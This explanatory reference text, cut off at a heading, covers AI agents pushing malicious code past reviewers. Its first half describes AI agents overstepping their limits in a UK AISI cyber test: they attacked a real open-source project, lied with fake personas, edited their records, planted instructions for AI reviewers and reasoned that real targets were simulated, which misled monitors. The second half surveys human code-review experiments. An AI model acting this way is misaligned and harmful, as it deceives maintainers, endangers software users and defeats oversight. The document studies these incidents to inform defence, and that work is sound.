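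In the last week of July, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request to myNetwork, a network-scanning program. He posted a public warning on the project that the change contained hidden malware. Reuters (2026) reconstructed the exchange from archived GitHub messages and emails. The agent replied from its own account that the change was harmless. Then a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, agreed that the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Posts from both accounts argued in detail that Demir was wrong.

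AISI adds that after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered continuing under a new identity. The creator of myNetwork sided with Demir and rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

All of AISI's 19 actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so the campaign on myNetwork lasted four days at most. Like the xz campaign, it used an invented supporter. In xz, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on behalf of someone who had already sent Collin months of useful patches. "Lena Brandt" vouched for a stranger, so the agent's pressure and false testimony were less believable than they would have been if it had done useful work first.

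### Who stopped it

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. But Reuters reports that Demir, who had no role in the project, read the change and noticed what was wrong with it, and that the maintainer then refused it. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without Demir's warning, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer to ask. AISI also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. This person may well be Demir.

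He was there largely by chance. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer, and he wanted to improve his CV by contributing to projects. An outsider like him would not have been in a company's private repository.

Demir also came to doubt his own finding. He told Reuters that the two accounts' public replies had led him to "second-guess" himself and wonder if his accusation was unfair, even though he had found the malware himself and was right about it. A false supporter can make a correct objection look like an unfair accusation, and a decent person may then hold back even when the technical case has not changed.

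Demir checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood firm. The chatbot was outside the dispute, although a model from the same company was behind the accounts arguing with him. If the chatbot had wrongly called the code safe, he would have faced three voices instead of two. He recalled his doubts in an interview about three weeks later, when he already knew the outcome, so hindsight may have affected his memory. Still, people rarely volunteer that a liar nearly convinced them, which makes his admission more credible.

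Demir had assumed he was dealing with a person, because the other side was lying and he did not think an AI could lie to real developers. That assumption did no harm in this case, but it might in others if a reviewer treated a second account's support as an independent opinion just because it read like a human's.

A separate safeguard, AISI's general network security, ended the run. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found the pull request while investigating the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise.

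### What the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses of a model. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, leading the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the task's intended scope to succeed.

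AISI concludes that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it does not claim to know how likely it would be elsewhere. The misconfiguration does not fully excuse the behaviour, since agents in some runs went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also says the tested configurations are not commercially available, but this is only partly reassuring, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its generally available sibling, Fable 5.

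These conditions matter much more for judging how readily an agent would attack a project than for judging how people respond when one does. Demir and the maintainer were not test subjects, did not know that an exercise was under way, and were protecting software that people could install. The incident is therefore unusually realistic evidence about reviewers, although it concerns only two people.

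The AISI case also has a known number of attempts, which the xz and event-stream cases lack. AISI can say what happened in all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. According to iTnews, it then began scanning older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had covered about 40,000 transcripts by its August disclosure.

Anthropic's account grew more self-critical over the following months. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressed the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed the incident together with three others that the company had disclosed in July. The company blamed operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for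 the sake of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic has an interest in how people understand the episode, but its criticism of its own model agrees with AISI's findings.

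"Motivated reasoning" here refers to what the model wrote while it worked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own follow-up, found that the model often described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. It did so on weak evidence. For instance, when a project contained a file of instructions for Claude, it would infer that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In simulated replays, evidence that the maintainer was real did not reliably stop it.

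AISI had said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the later findings don't fully settle what, if anything, the model believed. The answer makes no difference to the person reviewing the pull request. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for a fictional character can write exactly the same reassuring messages as one that knows the maintainer is real, so the reviewer could not detect the mistake from the conversation.

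### How narrow the margin was

AISI credited human judgement and caution with stopping the worst outcomes, but warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Human review succeeded on myNetwork against an author who lied and brought a false witness, but a single success doesn't rule out a very low true success rate. Even a review process that stopped only one attack in twenty would have a 5% chance of stopping the first.

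The agent could not merge its own code, so it had to persuade someone who could. The project had nothing else that would have blocked the malicious change if the maintainer had believed "Lena Brandt". At Fedora two months earlier, a maintainer raised an objection but then gave way to a persistent agent, in a case where the stakes looked lower and nobody suspected malice. The word "malware" in Demir's warning may have made refusal easier than it was for the Anaconda maintainer, who only disagreed about whether a fix was correct.

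AISI's planned remedies mostly concern its own tests. It is tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. These measures would keep a test agent away from outside projects, but they would not help a maintainer facing someone else's agent. AISI recommends that everyone else follow standard security practice and check outside code carefully, which again relies on people being vigilant.

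The agent also lost little by being refused. By the time GitHub suspended its fake personas, it had already considered returning under another one. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on supply-chain security, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. Because new identities are easy to create, the same agent could approach many maintainers at once and would need only one tired maintainer to give in.

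None of the four agents cultivated a reviewer as Jia Tan did, and the AISI agent could hardly have done so in a run that lasted days. That requires an identity and a memory that persist from one contribution to the next. In AISI's exercise, however, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them.

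## Simulated tests: how often AI models try to influence a reviewer

One agent carried out the attack on myNetwork in a single run, so it gives little idea of how often other models would try to get bad code past a maintainer. AISI has since tried to measure this in simulation, where an agent can lie without a real maintainer having to deal with it.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the replays, they resumed the July incident from an edited summary to find out what would make a model stop attacking. In the scenario test, they gave eight models 100 invented exercises and recorded how far the models went towards an attack. The researchers could read the reasoning the models wrote while working and, as in July, they switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses.

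### Replaying the incident

A long task eventually produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized Mythos 5's run this way at the point where it was about to submit the malicious change, then edited the summary. They replaced misleading terms, such as "personas" for the developers it was targeting, with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. For example, they noted that the task had never named the accounts involved and explicitly stated that an attack would affect real people.

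In some runs, the researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a second AI system supplied realistic results for its commands. In others, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the added facts did not change its behavior. Even with all 16, it went on attacking in all 25 runs. "Attacking" includes preparing an attack, so a real maintainer might not have received malicious code every time.

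The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. This instruction also appeared in a summary that still listed the next steps of the attack, whereas such limits would normally appear in the user's instructions. Even so, an agent that attacks in about one in eight runs after being told not to is not under reliable control.

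Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Both OpenAI models in the comparison (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more of Anthropic's (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models that stopped typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

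An agent's answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it resumes its task. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people have given it. Järviniemi's team suspects that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but would need details of Anthropic's training to check this.

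### One hundred invented exercises

The replays started with an attack already under way, so AISI built the scenario test to find out how often models start one. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail. An AI model wrote the 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model starts with a cybersecurity challenge, a list of the networks it may attack, and a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed. Internet access appears to have been left open by accident. A run can last up to 200 turns, and Claude Opus 5 simulates everything the model encounters, including GitHub and the maintainers of outside projects.

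Järviniemi and colleagues recorded whether each run reached any of five stages: investigating an outside party, developing and testing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. They found that models differed greatly in how often they tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
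|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
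| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same attitude might have got further. In the replays, where someone else's attack was already partly built, GPT-5.5 often continued it. Many runs stalled at the sign-up checks for new accounts, so the rates might have been higher with more time or weaker checks.

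The rates of creating a fake identity and influencing a reviewer are more relevant to oversight than the delivery rate. The delivery rate doesn't measure how often models influenced reviewers, because models sometimes tried to deliver code without first trying to influence a reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs (27%) and influenced a reviewer in 11 (6%), a larger gap than for the other models. It wrote so much that it ran out of room before the test ended in 153 runs, which may explain the gap.

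An agent counts as influencing a reviewer even if it only opens a pull request containing malicious code and asks for a merge. But Souly and colleagues also saw GPT-6 Astra return under new identities after a setback, describe its changes in ways that concealed their purpose, and use fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions before the malicious one.

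Like Jia Tan, GPT-6 Astra sent harmless work first, but it did so within a single session. Souly's team does not report how often agents did this. Runs of at most 200 turns are also too short to show whether an agent would keep up a relationship with a maintainer for months, or whether the maintainer would come to read its changes less carefully.

The test also doesn't show whether any of these tactics would work on people. Opus 5 decided whether the simulated maintainer gave in, and a model doesn't face the pressures a human maintainer might, such as a day job, a backlog and guilt about an unpaid hobby project. The scenario test therefore measures how often a reviewer might face an attack, but none of the three probabilities that determine whether review stops it. Opus 5 also graded the runs and was one of the eight models tested. AISI's researchers refined the grading instructions and checked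 them against human judgement, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't fully remove it.

Another reason not to read 60% as a forecast is that AISI's instructions for generating the scenarios included guidance on what tends to provoke this behaviour. The tasks also involved breaking into computers, and the honest approaches had already failed. In ordinary work, such as correcting the date on an invoice, an agent can normally do the task honestly. Anthropic argues that attacks like those in the tests are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for malware and invented engineers, but it is less reassuring about milder pressure, since the Fedora agent wore down a maintainer over an ordinary bug fix.

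The July exercise offers a rough comparison from outside the simulator. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds. In five of them, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer that reviewer. Including the myNetwork run, Mythos 5 tried to influence a reviewer in at least six of its 43 runs, or 14%. AISI had misconfigured some of those runs, so this isn't a natural rate either.

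### What clearer instructions changed

Adding one sentence to the user's message made GPT-6 Astra attack less often. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which it had most often exceeded its scope and added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. Anyone who runs an agent can easily add such a sentence, but a maintainer who receives the agent's code cannot tell whether they did.

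On the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, and an automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automated. The agent accepted a reply that contained no human decision, and a similar problem can arise later in the process, when a merge record shows an approval that nobody consciously gave.

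### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated as "motivated reasoning". They mean that the model wrongly concluded its approach was safe and acceptable when it should have weighed the available evidence. They think the "motive" is probably completing the assigned task rather than a hidden goal, though they find this hard to establish.

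Their main evidence is that the models' errors all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, then counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In some answers, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes the point in dispute. In others, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulated world, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, though a merely careless model should have made some. Mythos 5 also used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

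In 25 runs, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and as the attack went on it increasingly gave the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated. But the evidence mostly pointed the other way when the researchers had Opus 5 judge the results of Mythos 5's commands without seeing its reasoning. Opus 5 found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

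Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September about different incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during the company's own tests. In the Mythos 5 case, it showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In July the company had said that the models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. It now regrets basing such a strong claim on what the models wrote.

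Neither AISI nor Anthropic has identified a definite cause. AISI's team suggests that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of that idea. Both organisations rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reach decisions.

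Such reasoning is dangerous because it can convince a reviewer. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A person who relies on an agent's account of its own work to decide how closely to examine the code could be misled in the same way.

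### Why newer models attacked less

The fall from Mythos 5's 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% would make a large difference if it held outside the test. If reviewers stopped 36% of bad changes, the invented figure from the start of this reference, Mythos 5 would get about 384 malicious changes through in 1,000 such tasks and Mythos 5.1 about two. To get Mythos 5 down to two through review alone, reviewers would have to stop 99.7% of its attempts.

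*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found an improvement in October, when its replays showed newer models beginning the attack on the GitHub project far less often. Anthropic's September study of its own incidents included an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

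That 30% is far higher than the 1% and 0.3% that the same two models scored in AISI's scenarios, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on the setting. The replays also suggest this, since both models frequently continued an attack that was already under way. Low rates of starting an attack may therefore offer little protection when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

Better training is one explanation for the improvement, and Anthropic has some direct evidence for it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among its production models on a test it had kept out of training. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning on that test fell.

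The other explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often the model attacks elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, whereas newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. In the replays, such suspicions generally led models not to attack. AISI therefore does not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

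A rough calculation helps to show how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. Assume that a model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, which is about 61% of the time. Its overall rate is then

(1 − share of runs with suspicion) × 61%

Test awareness alone could bring this rate down to Opus 5's 1% only if the model suspected a test in about 98% of runs. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% would require suspicion in 99.5%. Those shares are so high that better training probably contributed too. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and when AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would remain if the model thought it was doing ordinary work.

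GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, could be too high. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other models. A model may attack more readily if it treats the setting as fake. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main comparisons in the replays for this reason.

There are reasons not to dismiss the result, though. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of its evidence of fabrication was wrong. In one case it called a file's fingerprint fake for being 63 characters long, but the fingerprint had the correct 64. Models also make such statements in real work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported them in 0.76% of its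 internal traffic.

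## Experiments on reviewers: what they notice and what misleads them

In AISI's simulations, an AI model decided whether the maintainer gave in. Other researchers have planted faults in code and shown it to real programmers, so they know what a careful reviewer should have found. Most of these experiments measure only the second of the three steps, noticing the fault. The participants have all agreed to read the code, and no author is pressing them to approve it.

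### Planted vulnerabilities

In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application that contained seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of their success may have come from flagging more lines.

Reviewers usually aren't told to look for vulnerabilities. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not mention security. Each reviewer's code contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by accepting a user's input without checking it. In one version, the input went straight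 into a database command, a well-known weakness called SQL injection, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found it. In the other, the program accepted a negative number that would benefit the user, and only 14 of 66 (21%) noticed.

The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without saying what kind. On a second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the negative number. In all, 60 of the 146 never found the vulnerability. Some had seen an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, and assumed it was the vulnerability. A general warning seems to help mainly when a reviewer already knows what the fault looks like. Since a malicious change may not look like a textbook example, the lower detection rates are probably the better guide to how often reviewers would notice one.

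A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether an instruction before the review would work better. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 reviewers a 160-line code change that registered users on a website. The code wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log and protected stored passwords with a method that experts had long considered broken. One group received no special instruction. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some also had to work through a checklist.

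| What reviewers received | Found the leak into the log | Found the broken password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Request to focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Request and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Request and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request made a large difference, but the checklists brought no statistically significant further improvement, even the one written for this change. Across both vulnerabilities, reviewers with no instruction made 8 of a possible 66 discoveries (12%), and those with only the request made 44 of 82 (54%). With the request, the probability of finding a vulnerability was about 4.4 times as high, and the odds were about 8.4 times as high (44:38 compared with 8:58). *Less is More* describes the gain as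 an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is the ratio of odds.

That is still a remarkable return on a short instruction. With the invented figures from the start of this reference for reading (80%) and refusing (90%), the chance of stopping a bad change would be

0.8 × 0.12 × 0.9 ≈ 9% without the request

0.8 × 0.54 × 0.9 ≈ 39% with it

However, each participant read the request only once, before one review. The effect might wear off for a maintainer who sees the same reminder on every pull request.

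Such a simple request can help because reviewers often don't think about security. Developers in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) mentioned it mainly after the researchers asked. Some participants in the 2022 experiment thought finding security faults was somebody else's job, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. If the people responsible for that assessment assume the reviewer has checked for security faults, a change can be approved twice without anyone having looked for them.

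The exact percentages depend on who took part and why. Most of these reviewers were volunteers who read unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity, and many who opened the link never finished. Maintainers know their own code better and have more at stake. But people who join a study of code review can guess that there is something to find, and they don't have a queue of other pull requests waiting.

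### Other people's comments and the order of the files

Reviewers of a pull request can usually see earlier comments on it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, suspected that these comments might narrow reviewers' attention. People tend to be swayed by whatever comes to mind most easily (availability bias), so a comment about one type of bug might lead reviewers to overlook others.

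In one experiment, 85 developers reviewed code, and about half saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. When the comment concerned a missing check that reviewers rarely think about, 13 of 21 found a second instance of the same problem, compared with 2 of 17 who saw no comment. A comment about a more familiar logical error made no significant difference. The comments did not significantly reduce the number of people who found a different type of bug, but the groups were small. In one comparison, 14 of 21 found the other bug with a comment present and 14 of 17 without one, so some distraction remains possible.

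All the comments in the experiment were correct, like Sinan Can Demir's warning on myNetwork, which pointed the maintainer to a real danger. The result is a good reason to keep reviews open to outsiders. Nobody in the experiment acted like "Lena Brandt" by assuring the others that faulty code was clean.

The team also cites Thongtanunam and Hassan's observational study of two large open-source projects, which is relevant to cultivating a reviewer. Reviewers were more likely to vote for a patch if they had often worked with its author. Familiarity might make people more lenient, or people might keep working with authors whose patches are good. The records alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

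The order of the files can matter too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 people a five-file code change with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of them. One bug was an overlooked boundary case in a discount rule. 34 of 56 people (61%) found it when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when its file came last. For the other bug, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

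Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet nearly three quarters of them said that a bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it, so reviewers may not be able to correct for a bias they don't notice. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files that appeared later tended to receive fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, but this result is consistent with the experiment.

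The paper suggests that review tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell reviewers where to start. The second idea suits an honest colleague such as Ana, who knows which part of her change is difficult. But an author who wants a bad change approved could use it to steer reviewers away from the problem.

### Complicated code and the author's label

GitHub lets reviewers propose a small revision that others can accept with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to decide whether to accept such a revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI.

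Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label. Labels may still matter, but this result contrasts with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which practitioners said they were more willing to block AI-written changes. People may overestimate how strict they are with AI, or they may be stricter about a whole pull request than about a small suggestion during a review.

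An older experiment seems to show that reviewers judge code more harshly when they think a machine wrote it. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) had 37 students review 60 small pull requests in a brain scanner. A picture with each request presented its author as a man, a woman or a machine, and the researchers changed these labels between two versions of the test to compare responses to the same code. Students accepted 78.0% of changes with the machine label, 79.7% with a man's picture and 84.4% with a woman's.

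The overall differences are statistically significant but small, and most of the variation comes from the women's pictures. The gap between the machine and the men is 1.7 percentage points, on fewer than 600 decisions each, which by a rough calculation could easily arise by chance. The "machine" was also an automated repair tool, not a modern AI agent that explains its work in fluent English, and the students had only 25 seconds per change. The results of Huang and colleagues therefore give little reason to think that experienced maintainers would reject an agent's code because of its label.

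A label saying who wrote the code may still affect how people read it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants checked and repaired faulty code, and some were told that an AI model had written it. Those who were told did better. They also seemed to search the surrounding code more often, although that difference fell short of statistical significance. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) tracked reviewers' eye movements and found that their behaviour differed with the stated origin of a patch. But participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool, so labelling code as machine-written doesn't always make reviewers suspicious.

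Telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code therefore seems a useful way to get them to check it, but not a reliable way to get them to reject it. The finding about complexity is more worrying, because complexity makes reviewers more likely to accept something wrong, and an agent can write complicated code without intending to overwhelm anyone. The experiments cannot settle whether hiding an author's name would make review safer, because these labels are unlike a reputation that a contributor has built up with a maintainer over months.

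### Why attention falls

Review fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's attention as reviews become more numerous, larger or more monotonous. Psychologists have studied related problems for decades, mostly in tasks much simpler than reading code. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

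The boundary bug that reviewers missed in the last file fits this pattern, and Fregnan and colleagues mention falling attention as one explanation. They also suggest that reviewers may have used up their working memory, the small store of information that people hold in mind during a task. Unlike Mackworth's observers, code reviewers have to remember what one function does while they read another. They can also take a break, run the program or go back to a line, so we can't tell from his results how quickly a programmer's attention would fall.

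People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, a task a little like screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. People who hardly ever find anything seem to give up sooner and get used to answering no.

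A malicious pull request is surely rarer than that in most projects. If one change in 1,000 were malicious, a person who reviewed ten every working day would see one about every 20 weeks and approve hundreds of harmless changes in between. All the participants in the vulnerability experiments reviewed code that contained a fault, so their detection rates may be higher than a maintainer's would be in everyday work.

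Wolfe's 30% does not apply directly to code review. His observers made quick decisions about pictures, and later experiments found that much of the effect disappeared in easy searches if people could correct a hasty answer, but persisted in some harder ones. Reviewers can also correct themselves, at least until the code is merged. They find many small faults in ordinary code, which keeps them looking, though perhaps not for attacks. Regularly catching style errors and missed edge cases gives them little practice at finding an attack.

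Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people with a computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag and that people without it usually caught. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when their other instruments contradicted it. Code reviewers could make similar mistakes when the CI tests pass or an AI reviewer finds nothing suspicious, as in the ETHcode case.

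In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted faults, some starting from an AI-generated review. Developers who had an AI review tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. Perry and colleagues studied people writing code instead of reviewing it. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the 47 participants wrote less secure code when they had an AI assistant, yet were more confident that it was secure. AI help may have raised confidence only in the second experiment because judging a finished change feels different from writing one with help. The AI did not try to persuade anyone in either experiment.

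Advice about how much code a person can review often goes back to a 2006 study by Smart Bear, a company that sold a code review tool. MentorCruise's *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft* describes the study as covering 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. Smart Bear advised reviewing fewer than 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, and favoured a pace below about 300 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, the typical 922-line change at Bashi AI would take about three hours to review, and the 4,000-line ETHcode pull request would take more than 13.

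These figures are old, and they come from a vendor with a product to sell. Smart Bear counted the defects reviewers reported but did not know how many existed. A large change with few reported defects may have had an inattentive reviewer, or it may have contained fewer defects per line. The general advice to keep changes small has better support, since a later controlled experiment also found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. People put too much trust in the precise limits of 200 and 400 lines.

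### The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel maintainers without their knowledge. Using false names, they submitted a handful of small patches that looked like minor fixes but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. In a paper accepted by a leading security conference for 2021, they called such patches "hypocrite commits" and claimed that outsiders could get them through review. Wu and Lu said that when a maintainer approved one, they pointed out the flaw and offered a correct version before anyone could merge it.

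The dispute became public in April 2021, after another member of the group sent the kernel developers a batch of poor patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. Volunteers re-examined 435 commits. In May the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 were obsolete or fell outside the audit for other reasons.

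The board concluded that kernel developers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches among the deliberately flawed ones, and that review had worked as intended. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of maintainers approving them, and both sides had a reputation to defend. "Caught or ignored" also combines two very different outcomes. A maintainer who catches a flaw has noticed it, but an ignored patch is stopped only until someone reviews it, and its author can send it again. There were too few patches for either account to give a useful estimate of how often an attacker would succeed.

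The audit of the other commits may be better evidence of what reviewers notice. At least 64 of the 435, about 15%, were faulty but had passed review. The researchers maintained that they had sent the faulty commits in good faith, and the board did not report finding any hidden attack among them. Kernel review is stricter than review in many projects, but it still let these honest mistakes through.

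Wu and Lu withdrew the paper in April 2021, before the conference. They wrote that they had been wrong to study the kernel community without its knowledge or permission, and did not want a paper with flawed methods to become a model for others. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not human-subjects research, even though it tested people's judgement and took up volunteers' time.

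Asking for consent makes such a test harder to run, because people who expect a planted fault review code differently. The experiments by Braz and colleagues show how much even a short instruction can change a review. A project's leaders could still agree to a test at an unannounced time in the following year, as companies do when they hire security testers to attack them. A trusted insider would be ready to stop the faulty patch from being merged. Individual reviewers could agree or decline to take part without being told which patch was the test.

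### An author who answers back

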